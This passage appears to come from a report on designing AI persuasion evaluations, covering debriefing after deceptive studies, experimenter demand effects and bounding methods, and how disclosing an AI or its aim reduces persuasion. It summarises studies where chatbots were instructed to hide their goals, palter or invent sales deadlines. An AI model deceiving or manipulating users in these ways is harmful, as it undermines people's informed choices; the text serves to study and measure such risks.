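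The correction was also persuasion. When an AI argued against a theory from the start, belief fell by 12.1 points, and the corrective conversation probably worked in much the same way. According to an automated fact-check, 91 per cent of these theories were false, and it does people no harm to end up more sceptical of a false theory than they were before. If the subject were immigration or taxes, an overshoot of 6 points would mean the researchers had replaced one unrequested change of opinion with another.

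Costello and colleagues also found that hearing the case for one conspiracy theory raised people's belief in others that hadn't been discussed, and that people trusted AI more afterwards. The researchers measured both effects before the correction, which dealt with the theory under discussion. A developer that wants to leave participants as it found them would have to measure these effects again after it.

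### How long the change lasts without a correction

A failed debriefing matters because AI persuasion doesn't seem to wear off quickly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, more than a third of a conversation's effect remained after a month, so a 12-point shift would still be at least 4 points. In an experiment that Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, and the drop in belief had not faded after two months.

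Both figures come from conversations that mostly gave people accurate information. Researchers can't easily get a similar figure for false beliefs, because they would have to leave people misinformed for weeks. It would be much easier to justify measuring beliefs weeks after correcting an AI's arguments, but nobody appears to have done so. The closest substitute is Greene and Murphy's week-long follow-up, but their participants had read short news stories instead of arguing with an AI that answered their objections.

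### Strong persuaders and true arguments

Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to find models that are unusually good at changing minds, and these models leave debriefing the most to undo. If debriefing removes 80 per cent of any shift, people moved 10 points by a model end up 2 points from their original views, and people moved 30 points end up 6 points away.

There is some evidence that an older model's corrections can undo the effects of a more persuasive model, at least when the facts support the corrections. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracies by 23.2 points, about twice as much as GPT-4o had. GPT-4o delivered all the corrections, and these again reversed the effect.

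A debriefing won't always have many false claims to correct. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Only 6 per cent of its checkable claims in favour of the conspiracies were false, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average. It did this by emphasising some facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering. To correct this, a debriefing has to explain what the AI left out, which takes longer than rebutting a false claim and is easier to dispute.

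Changes in political opinion are even harder to undo. Someone who now supports a tax because an AI gave her three true facts and a moral argument has no single false belief to correct. The researchers can correct any errors, offer the best arguments against the tax and tell her that the AI was instructed to take one side, but they can't tell her what she would think if she had never taken part. They may not even be obliged to restore her old opinion, because persuading her with a sound argument that she weighed for herself isn't manipulation. But they are obliged to tell her that she heard only one side, especially if they had told her that the AI was neutral.

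Debriefing is easier when the products are invented. Once a participant learns that Fund A doesn't exist, her opinion of it no longer matters, whereas an opinion about a real company could still affect her choices after the study. The fictions in Google DeepMind's finance studies therefore made debriefing both necessary and easier. Using real past returns from funds that participants can't identify would keep most of this advantage and leave less to retract, although a general taste for risk could outlast the debriefing in either case.

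### Checking that it worked

Researchers who deceive participants can answer some of these doubts by testing whether the debriefing worked. Google DeepMind's compulsory quiz addresses the problem of people clicking through the page in a few seconds, but understanding a correction isn't always enough to undo the deception. Participants in a 1975 study still misjudged their ability after being told that their scores were random.

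It is better to ask the original opinion question again after the debriefing, as Costello and colleagues did, and then once more after a week or a month. Opinions drift anyway, so the later answers need a comparison, but researchers may not want to leave a comparison group uncorrected. Greene and Murphy solved this by giving each person a random half of the false stories first and keeping the other half for the follow-up. A persuasion test could similarly have each participant discuss two of four issues, chosen at random. A month later, the researchers would compare opinions on each issue between people who had discussed it and people who hadn't.

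The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how small the remaining shift must be. A difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the study was small. A developer could require, for example, that the remaining shift be under 2 points with 95 per cent confidence, and send everyone a further correction if it isn't. This would add the cost of a follow-up survey, but the ethics committee could then weigh a measured harm instead of assuming that the debriefing removed it.

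Of the 4,228 people who completed Greene and Murphy's original study, however, only 2,282 left a valid email address and 1,738 returned for the follow-up. Those who resented the deception or still believed the stories may have been less willing to return, which would make the debriefing look more effective than it was.

People who leave a persuasion test partway through may get no debriefing. In a covert study, the researchers may not even know whom to debrief. When the moderators of r/ChangeMyView announced the experiment, posters who had already left the subreddit could have missed the news. So could the other readers of those threads, who had seen the same invented experiences and whose opinions nobody had measured.

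## Experiments that reveal what the researcher expects

Researchers who never tell a cover story have less to correct in the debriefing. Psychologists use cover stories largely to prevent demand effects, in which participants guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly. The case for a cover story in an AI persuasion test therefore depends partly on how large these effects are. Researchers have measured them directly by telling only some participants the hypothesis and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

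Warning participants that the AI is trying to persuade them gives them a reason to resist it. Revealing the hypothesis is different because it lets them please the researcher by acting as expected.

### Helpful, contrary and indifferent participants

The psychologist Martin Orne raised the problem in 1962. He thought that people in experiments try to be "good subjects". They use hints from the recruitment notice, the materials and the researcher's manner to guess what the researcher expects, and then do it. Later researchers described two other types: contrary participants, who do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants, and indifferent ones. Contrary participants would make a chatbot look less persuasive than it is, so the direction of the error depends on who is in the sample.

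*The good-subject effect* supports Orne's view. Before a laboratory task, a confederate told 100 participants what the study was supposedly about. *The good-subject effect* reports that participants tended to confirm the hypothesis, though this depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter.

A demand effect occurs only if participants act on their guess about what the researcher expects. *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* distinguishes between forming a hypothesis about the study, having a motive to act on it, and being able to do so. In a persuasion test, acting on it is easy because a participant only has to move a slider.

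Cover stories are meant to stop the process at the first step. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, give several examples from political science. One researcher told participants that a study of implicit racial attitudes was about "people and places in the news". Participants in a study of how party labels influence opinion heard that it was about how well the internet provides information on current issues. Google DeepMind's beta-test stories could do the same, since people who think they are trying out a platform have less reason to suppose that anyone hopes they will change their minds.

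### Telling people the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether this precaution is necessary. They repeated five well-known experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people, recruited through MTurk and the survey company Qualtrics.

- Participants read about a white supremacist group's planned rally, in an article that either did or didn't emphasise free speech, and said whether they would allow it.
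- They chose between news stories from outlets friendly or unfriendly to their own party.
- They decided whether the US should use force against a country developing nuclear weapons, which was either a democracy or not.
- They gave their views on restricting welfare after reading about a recipient who was either unlucky or lazy.
- They judged a job applicant with a stereotypically white or African American name.

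All but the last replication produced results much like the originals. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, the hypothesis and left others to guess it. In one survey they gave different groups opposite hypotheses, each with a plausible reason. In three surveys they also offered some people a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis.

They then calculated how much this information changed the effect of each experiment:

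(treatment − control, among people who knew the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, among people who were left to guess).

If the free-speech article raises support for the rally by 10 points among people left to guess the hypothesis and by 13 points among people who know it, then knowing the hypothesis has added 3 points to the effect.

In the actual surveys, knowing the hypothesis didn't detectably increase the measured effects. In one of the news experiments, it seemed to make people slightly less likely to confirm the hypothesis, but this didn't recur when the researchers repeated the experiment. On MTurk, the bonus increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points and the effect in the welfare experiment by 5 points (a borderline result). It made no detectable difference in the Qualtrics samples. So some MTurk workers could give researchers the result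 they wanted, but they did so only when offered a bonus.

Participants who weren't told the hypothesis may have guessed it, so both groups' responses could include the same demand effect. About a third of them picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. To check whether this mattered, Mummolo and Peterson measured how people who had guessed correctly in one experiment responded to the next. The effect was 6 points larger among these people than among the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference were real and entirely due to demand, it would have raised the average effect only from about 18 points to 21.

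The researchers also subtracted 3 points from each of 40 effects in an earlier set of survey experiments, and only two lost statistical significance. This is reassuring for a political scientist who wants to know whether an effect exists, but less so for a developer whose model scored 2 points above or below a threshold.

### Asking for high and low answers

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, pushed participants in both directions. In seven online experiments, about 19,000 people did one of eleven tasks common in economics, such as dividing $1 with a stranger, investing in a risky project or pressing keys for ten minutes. The researchers told some people that they expected a high answer and others that they expected a low one.

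They used two wordings. In the weak one, they told participants, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" (or less) than they normally would. In the strong one, they said, "You will do us a favor if you" invest more (or less). The table compares the effects of the two wordings in the versions of the tasks with real payments.

| Wording | Average gap between the "high" and "low" groups | Range across tasks | Average gift out of $1, "low" and "high" groups |
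|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.13 standard deviations | About 0 to 0.29 | 32 and 38 cents |
| Strong | About 0.6 standard deviations | 0.23 to 1.06 | 25 and 43 cents |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.13 standard deviations would be about 3 points and 0.6 would be 15.

The 0.13 figure is the difference between people pushed towards higher responses and people pushed towards lower ones. If the method's assumptions hold, the demand effect in a study that states no expectation is at most that large, and it may be much smaller. The strong wording gives a more cautious limit, but it openly asks participants for a favour, and few studies do anything like that.

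In a further test, 999 people decided how much of a dollar to invest or give away, first without any statement and then with a strong one. About 65 per cent changed their choice in the requested direction, 30 per cent didn't change it, and 5 per cent changed it in the opposite direction. Contrary responses may be more common when people care about the subject.

### Putting limits on a treatment effect

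Researchers usually rely on a control group to remove influences that have nothing to do with the treatment. A control group removes a demand effect only if the effect is equally large in both groups:

measured effect = true effect + demand in the treatment group − demand in the control group.

De Quidt and colleagues illustrate this with a person who would naturally give a stranger $4 out of $10, whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. When the stranger knows, the giver thinks the researcher wants him to be generous, so he gives $5. When the stranger doesn't know, the giver thinks the researcher wants him to be selfish, so he gives nothing. The researcher finds a $5 effect that comes entirely from these beliefs. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the treatment changes what people think the researcher wants.

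Their solution is to strengthen demand on purpose and measure how much the result changes, as in the following hypothetical test of the investment chatbot.

1. Assign people at random to talk with the chatbot or only to read about the funds.
2. Within each group, tell a random half that you expect people who see these instructions to put more into the risky fund than they normally would. Tell the other half that you expect them to put in less.
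3. Calculate the average change in each of the four groups.
4. For the lower limit, take the chatbot group that heard "less" and subtract the reading group that heard "more".
5. For the upper limit, take the chatbot group that heard "more" and subtract the reading group that heard "less".

If *A* is the average for the chatbot groups and *C* the average for the reading groups, the true effect lies between

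*A*(less) − *C*(more) and *A*(more) − *C*(less).

Here is an invented set of results, in percentage points moved into the risky fund.

| Group | Heard "less" | Heard "more" |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with the chatbot | 10 | 13 |
| Only read about the funds | 1 | 2 |

The lower limit is 10 − 2 = 8 points and the upper limit is 13 − 1 = 12. The range is 4 points wide because the statements moved the chatbot groups apart by 3 points and the reading groups by 1. If neither statement had any influence, the two limits would be the same.

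De Quidt and colleagues did this with the key-pressing task, in which some people earned a cent for every 100 points and others earned nothing extra. With the strong wording, paid people scored about 1,800 when asked to work less hard and 1,970 when asked to work harder. Unpaid people scored about 1,020 and 1,620. The effect of pay therefore lay between 180 points (1,800 minus 1,620) and 950 points (1,970 minus 1,020). The weak wording gave a range of 530 to 588, and an ordinary comparison without any statements gave 541. Both ranges show that pay made people work harder, but the range from the strong wording is too wide to give a useful idea of how much.

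The method depends on three assumptions.

- **The statements don't backfire.** People who hear "more" must not, on average, do less. The method can tolerate a few contrary participants but not a large number.
- **The statements are stronger than the study's own hints.** If a participant is already certain that the researchers want her to move towards the risky fund, a mild statement that they expect less may not cancel out that belief, and the true effect could fall outside the limits.
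- **The statements change only what people think the researcher wants.** They must not change how people see the choice itself.

Researchers can check the first assumption by adding a group that hears neither statement. They can't check the second directly, because nobody can observe what people would have done without any demand.

Researchers can announce opposite expectations without lying, because they do expect people who read "more" to do more and people who read "less" to do less. But participants have to believe these statements. De Quidt and colleagues note that the limits become invalid if people are so used to second-guessing researchers that they ignore them. Deception in a shared subject pool can therefore also undermine a method that would help researchers avoid deception.

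A developer also has to pay for four groups instead of two, and each limit has its own sampling error. De Quidt and colleagues found similar results with a cheaper version, in which everyone finishes the study as usual and then answers the main question again with one of the statements attached.

### Whether the risk is small

Economists are now not very worried about demand effects. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to handle them, that the bounding method works well when doubts remain, and that the evidence suggests their impact is limited. This summary matches that of their 2024 handbook chapter, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, so the review may not take account of the newest experiments.

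Psychologists have found larger and less predictable effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers openly varied what participants thought the hypothesis was. On average, people moved towards the hypothesis by about 0.21 standard deviations, but the expected range for a new study ran from 0.46 away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. On the opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that means anything from 12 points too low to 22 points too high, a range that would include many of the AI effects described earlier.

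Much of the disagreement may come from where the studies took place. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) report in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* that most of the samples in that meta-analysis were students who took part in person, and that the effects were smaller online. A student in the same room as the researcher has more clues about what the researcher expects, and perhaps more reason to be agreeable. AI persuasion tests mostly take place online, so the lower estimates are probably more relevant to them.

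A less reassuring explanation for the low estimates is that online participants don't read the instructions. In the first set of Mummolo and Peterson's survey experiments, explicitly telling participants the hypothesis raised the share who could later identify it by only 14 to 19 percentage points. If 19 people in every 100 learn the hypothesis and each moves her answer by 5 points, the group average moves by less than 1 point. A survey could easily miss that, even though the people who understood had changed their answers noticeably. The Qualtrics participants, who didn't respond to the bonus, also seemed less attentive than the MTurk workers.

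De Quidt and colleagues found some support for this explanation. About 65 per cent of the people in their nationally representative panel failed an attention check, and those who passed responded significantly more to the statements. A participant who has to write several replies to a chatbot can't ignore it as easily as a paragraph of instructions, so if demand effects grow with attention, estimates from surveys will be too low for AI tests.

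Woodley and colleagues provide the best answer to the inattention objection. They ran three experiments on Prolific, an online panel, with 2,252 experienced participants who had very high approval ratings. In the first, people divided $1 with a stranger. When the researchers said they expected generosity, 57 per cent of participants later identified that as the hypothesis, compared with 14 per cent of those told nothing. Many had clearly understood the information, but the informed group gave 35 cents on average and the other group gave 32, a difference that was not statistically significant. Attentive participants did not respond more strongly than inattentive ones. The other two experiments, on a moral dilemma and on attitudes towards a group, found no significant effect either. The researchers had predicted effects of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations.

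In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested a worst case, in which a dishonest researcher tries to reverse a well-known finding by asking the treatment group, as a favour, to respond in one direction and the control group to respond in the other. Among 236 students, 756 MTurk workers and 732 people on Prolific, no directional finding disappeared or changed sign. In the two online samples, though, the requests could create an apparent effect where earlier research had found none.

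The size of the effects did change. When the researchers promised to match students' donations to a food bank, the amount it received rose by $7.65 if they made no request for a favour, and by $6.20 if they made requests designed to shrink that increase. Matching raised the total either way, but a drop of about a fifth could matter when an effect is compared with a threshold.

A researcher writing on the World Bank's blog adds that the stakes in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments were trivial and that participants never met the researchers or expected to deal with them again. People who have received a large grant may report good results because they hope for another. Most participants in AI tests have no continuing relationship with the developer. A test on a company's own customers could be different, particularly if they think their answers will affect their access to the product.

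### Opinion scales before and after a conversation

The purpose of an AI persuasion test is much easier to guess than that of most of these experiments. A participant rates her support for a policy, spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rates the policy again on the same scale. She can easily guess that the researchers want to know whether she has changed her mind. In an ordinary survey experiment, she would see only one version of an article and answer once.

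Telling a participant that the researchers expect her to move towards the chatbot's side may have no effect because she has already worked that out. Telling her that they expect people to move less than they normally would is a more informative test for demand. If that doesn't reduce the measured effect either, there is much less reason to think that people were moving their sliders to be helpful.

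Woodley and colleagues' third experiment is the closest of these tests to an AI study because it measured how much people's ratings changed from before an intervention to after it. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards a group on a 100-point scale. Telling them that the researchers expected a larger or a smaller change moved the average by less than half a point in either case, and the confidence intervals rule out shifts of more than about 1.3 points. AI conversations often move opinions by around 10 points, so a demand effect of that size would explain little of the result. The finding needs repeating with a long argument about politics or money.

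In studies of political persuasion, some participants may try to thwart the result they think the researcher wants. Woodley and colleagues describe a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their own aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link the two. Someone with strong views on immigration might similarly refuse to move the slider that records her opinion because she doesn't want to be counted as a gullible voter. In that case, a cover story would raise the measured effect, and a study without one would understate the danger of AI persuasion.

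Asking for an opinion first can also reduce the measured effect, even if participants don't guess the hypothesis. People like to seem consistent, and someone who has just rated her support at 30 may be reluctant to raise it to 60 after ten minutes. In one study of how opinions last, researchers asked the main question only in the final survey because they worried that people would feel pressure to repeat an earlier answer. The wish to be helpful can raise the measured effect, so the net error could be small even if both wishes are strong.

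A developer can test whether asking for participants' opinions at the start affects the result by asking a random half of them only at the end. If the average difference between the chatbot group and the control group is the same in both halves, the first question did not change the measured effect. Asking only at the end requires more participants, because first answers help account for how much people differed to begin with. The developer could instead ask for the first opinion some days earlier, in a separate survey with many unrelated questions, which would hide the purpose better without any false statement.

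The choice of control group also affects how much demand remains in the estimate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the control group had no persuasive conversation and so had no particular reason to think anyone wanted them to change their views. Any demand the conversation created therefore stays in the estimate. Google DeepMind's flip cards gave arguments for the same side as the chatbot, so people who read them could guess much the same about what the researchers wanted, and more of the demand should cancel out. A comparison between two chatbots should cancel still more, since participants see the same screen and follow the same steps. This follows from the arithmetic, but these experiments don't measure how much demand a chat creates compared with a set of cards.

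### Whether money protects the result

De Quidt and colleagues also tested whether real payments reduce demand effects. They randomly assigned people to real or hypothetical versions of the same choices, with $1 at stake. The two groups responded about equally to the researchers' statements. In the key-pressing task, unpaid people responded to the strong wording around 3.5 times as strongly as paid people did, but the weak wording produced no such pattern.

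A small bonus is therefore weak protection against participants doing what they think the researcher expects. The $1 that American participants could invest in Google DeepMind's finance studies was no larger than the stakes in these experiments. Larger amounts might work better, since few people would give up $50 to help confirm a stranger's hypothesis, but de Quidt and colleagues did not test stakes of that size.

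In Google DeepMind's policy studies, the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did but did not significantly increase donations. Some participants may have moved their sliders to be agreeable and then kept their money. It is just as possible that they really changed their minds, but not enough to donate. Repeating the opinion question with a statement that the researchers expected little change would help to separate these explanations.

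On current evidence, demand effects probably add no more than a few points to the result of an online persuasion test, and they may add nothing. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that researchers may not need to hide a hypothesis, by deception or otherwise, to prevent these effects. They accept that researchers can have other reasons for a cover story, such as getting people to take a task seriously. Such reasons are a better defence of Google DeepMind's invented platforms than preventing demand effects.

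However, the bounding method has a particular weakness in AI studies. A statement that the researchers expect people to move towards the risky fund is supposed to change only what participants think the researchers want. But it may also make a careful participant realise that the chatbot is there to sell her the fund, and she may start to argue back. The statement would then have changed her resistance (*r*) as well as her eagerness to help (*d*), and the researchers can't separate the two effects using the four group averages.

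## Experiments that disclose the AI or warn of its aim

A few teams have compared people who knew what an AI was trying to do with people who didn't. Such comparisons are the most direct way to estimate *r*, the part of the effect that resistance removes, and give a first idea of how much persuasion an honest test would miss.

Researchers could disclose three facts about the investment chatbot: that it is an AI, that it has instructions to push the risky fund, and that it may use false claims or manipulative tactics to do so. People can know one of these facts without knowing the others. A bank's customers usually know that the assistant on its website is a machine, but they may never wonder whether the bank earns a commission on the products the assistant recommends. Showing that one disclosure is harmless is therefore little evidence that the other two are.

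### Telling people that the partner is an AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The rise was 0.1 points larger with the AI label than with no label, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points smaller to 2.0 points larger. It was 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the false human label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand and described the AI as an expert, so a more sceptical label might have had a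 larger effect.

The same seems to hold in some conversations. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an AI argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. The researchers told some people that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the description made no significant difference. "Expert" only implied a human, though. In their closing comments, 45 per cent of that group clearly thought they had talked with a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

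A label can also fail because people already know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A third saw no label, and another third saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both identifying the partner as an AI. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. Afterwards, 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group said they had talked with an AI chatbot, and almost 30 per cent of those who had seen no label wrongly recalled seeing one. Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because in Gallegos and colleagues' study only 31 per cent of readers who saw no label thought an AI had written their message, and labels made no difference to persuasion there either.

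*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find a large difference. In this experiment with 554 people, an AI argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking with an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking with a human, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker.

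However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. These people were similar to the remaining participants in age, education and initial beliefs, but that doesn't show the AI persuaded them equally well. By a rough calculation, if none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would reduce the average drop under the human label from 13 points to about 9, and most of the gap would disappear.

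Disclosing the AI may still have an effect when the topic is health. Ballot and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and they suspect that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on subjects that affect them personally. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive.

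How much disclosing the AI reduces persuasion depends on what people would otherwise believe. A label reduces it little or not at all in these studies compared with saying nothing, but might reduce it by almost half on a health topic compared with falsely claiming that the partner is human. A developer that wants to know how persuasive its ordinary assistant is can therefore tell participants that it is an AI, though the result won't necessarily show how persuasive the same model could be while posing as a nurse.

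### Why warnings create resistance

Researchers who study attitude change in the laboratory have traditionally given participants a cover story instead of a warning. They assume a warning would make people resist, according to Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003). Wood and Quinn collected experiments from the 1960s to the 1990s to find out what forewarning does.

Their data include 17 experiments in which warned and unwarned people received the same message. Warned people changed their opinions less in 14 of them, and the median reduction was 0.42 standard deviations. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 10 points, which is as large as the effect of many AI conversations. The true figure is probably smaller, because 13 of the experiments warned fewer than 60 people, and small experiments are more likely to be published when they happen to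 find a large effect.

The main explanation for the resistance is that warned people prepare. Someone told that a speaker will argue for higher tuition fees can think of objections beforehand and look for flaws during the speech. This takes effort, so people do it mostly when the outcome matters to them.

In two 1992 experiments by Chen and colleagues, both in Wood and Quinn's collection, a warning caused very strong resistance among people for whom the issue was important and almost none among the rest. When the researchers distracted people between the warning and the message, the resistance disappeared. The groups were tiny, so the effect sizes are unreliable, but the pattern fits well with the explanation that warnings work by giving people a chance to think of counterarguments. People may also resist without any counterarguments, simply because they dislike someone trying to change their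 minds, which psychologists call reactance.

A warning can have the opposite effect before the message arrives. On topics that didn't matter much to them, people often shifted towards the position they were about to hear. Wood and Quinn think this protects people's self-image, since someone who already half agrees doesn't have to feel gullible later. The shift tends to disappear once the message arrives or is cancelled. In an AI test, researchers should therefore ask for the first opinion before they give the warning. Otherwise the starting score will already include some of the shift, and the chatbot will look less persuasive than it was.

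This research also suggests that a warning will matter most when the stakes are high. Someone deciding how to invest her retirement savings has more reason to prepare than someone discussing a policy she has barely thought about. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns high-stakes settings, so a warning could reduce the measured effect most in the settings the company most wants to test.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

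The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial saw the same AI label plus an account of the chatbot's aim. The card named the policy the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that one was to hide its goal from the user. During the chat, a banner repeated that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot had the same instructions in every group and no information about what each participant had seen.

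This disclosure cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points, about half the shift in the other two groups. The adjusted reduction was 6.8 points (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2), and the estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies.

The participants' answers fit the older explanation. Those who knew the aim said they had argued back more in their heads, and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They weren't significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people without the disclosure. But they reported their counterarguing only after giving their final opinion, so the trial can't establish that it caused the resistance.

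The card disclosed several things at once, and people may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot would hide its goal. Some may also have kept their sliders still to avoid looking gullible, in which case the chatbot influenced them more than they admitted. The comparison group also had some reason to be suspicious, since the researchers had told everyone that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The loss compared with people who suspect nothing could therefore be larger than half.

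In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found a much smaller loss. Their AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the ordinary version, which closely followed an earlier study that had described the AI as neutral. It fell by 9.1 points when the researchers told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 points in a third version that presented the conversation as a debate.

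The differences between these versions were not statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect a loss only if it exceeded half of the effect. The interval for the warning runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. So Costello and colleagues have good evidence that a warning doesn't eliminate the effect, but their result is compatible with a proportional loss as large as the one in the UK trial.

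The amount of detail in the warning is a more likely reason for the difference than the kind of argument, although nobody has tested both warnings in the same study. The kind of argument may also matter. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The ordinary version gave people evidence against their own reasons for believing the theory, and that evidence is just as good when they know why they are hearing it. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also relied on facts, and disclosure still halved its effect.

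### Warnings about bias and sponsorship

People can also learn that an AI is biased without learning exactly what it will try to do. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to correct the belief in a three-round conversation.

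Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. This warning reduced the change in belief by 23 per cent. A stronger version, which added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced it by 28 per cent (confidence interval 16 to 40). Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a message that mentioned bias without naming the favoured side. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, as would be expected from research on forewarning.

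A general warning did little to reduce the effect of biased writing suggestions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested completions that favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, and most didn't notice the bias. Telling them to be careful, either before or after the task, did not significantly reduce the shift.

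Writing suggestions may be unusually hard to resist. People can treat a chatbot's message as someone else's argument and answer it, but a writing suggestion appears in the middle of their own sentence. Even people who didn't accept any of the suggested text changed their opinions. The wording of the warnings may also have mattered. According to Unsung's blog post *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, the researchers modelled them on the warnings in real AI products, which tend to be short and general.

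The bookshop experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* included a version without deception. The researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some of the books and marked those books "Sponsored". In this version, 55.5 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without disclosure. One book in five was sponsored, so a random choice would have given 20 per cent. Measured from that baseline, disclosure removed about 14 per cent of the chatbot's influence, a reduction that was not statistically significant.

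Many participants seem not to have absorbed the warning. When asked which books the chatbot had promoted, those who had seen the labels were only 35 per cent accurate on average. After a full debriefing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had seen the labels, the same as among those who had received no warning. Those who had seen the labels apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

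In another version, the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its intent from customers. Only 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book, because a chatbot that has to be subtle can't push as hard. If a test tells participants nothing but has the chatbot promote its product openly, it could therefore overestimate what a manipulator that hides its intent would achieve.

### Warning that the AI may lie or manipulate

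No published trial appears to have warned a random half of its participants, before a persuasive conversation, that the AI might lie to or manipulate them. The consent forms that mentioned inaccurate information or persuasive language went to everyone in their studies. The card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial disclosed that the chatbot would hide its goal, but it also stated that the chatbot would present facts, evidence and expert opinions, which may have made the chatbot's claims more believable.

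Two other studies come close. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a chatbot with a hidden incentive, adapted from *The Hidden Puppet Master*, and tests an interface that discloses manipulation during the conversation as a defence. It can't show how a warning in a consent form would affect a test's results, because people don't see the form again when the chatbot tries to manipulate them.

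In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers told people that an AI's recommendations might be wrong. In two of the three experiments, people who read the warning followed biased recommendations less often. In the third, the warning did not stop people from following the AI's mistakes while they used it. But the participants were sorting items into categories, and the AI wasn't trying to persuade them.

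The missing trial matters because manipulation often depends on people not knowing about it. The investment chatbot, for example, falsely claims that the offer closes tonight. A woman who knows that the chatbot's job is to sell the fund may still believe this, since real sales have deadlines. If she knows that it may invent deadlines, the claim becomes much less persuasive, but the chatbot's honest arguments are as strong as before.

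A warning of false claims could therefore weaken a manipulative model much more than an honest one. If a developer tested models only on people who had received such a warning, a model that persuades with lies might lose most of its effect and look safer than a model that persuades with good evidence, which might keep most of its effect. The developer would then rank the models wrongly, although the comparison would work if the warning reduced every model's effect by the same proportion.

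But a general warning might also have little effect. People who know that some of a chatbot's claims may be false still have to work out which ones, and the chatbot may be the only expert in the conversation. In the misinformation study described earlier, a general explanation of memory errors did almost nothing to correct a false detail the researchers had not named.

None of the current figures show how much a warning reduces persuasion by lying. A developer could measure this by running two versions of the same chatbot, one restricted to truthful arguments and one free to invent claims, and warning a random half of the people who talk with each version.

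### How much persuasion disclosure removes

The table gives the main results. In the first four rows, the disclosure is that the partner is an AI. In the other four, it concerns the AI's aim or bias.

| Study | What people would otherwise think | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | No author given | About 10 points | About 10 points | None detected |
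| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | Nearly all already knew | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None detected |
| Boissin and colleagues | Partner is an "expert" | About 10 points (conspiracies) | About 10 points (conspiracies) | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | Partner is human | 13 points | 7 points | 45%, before allowing for exclusions |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | No mention of sponsors | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% | 14%, not significant |
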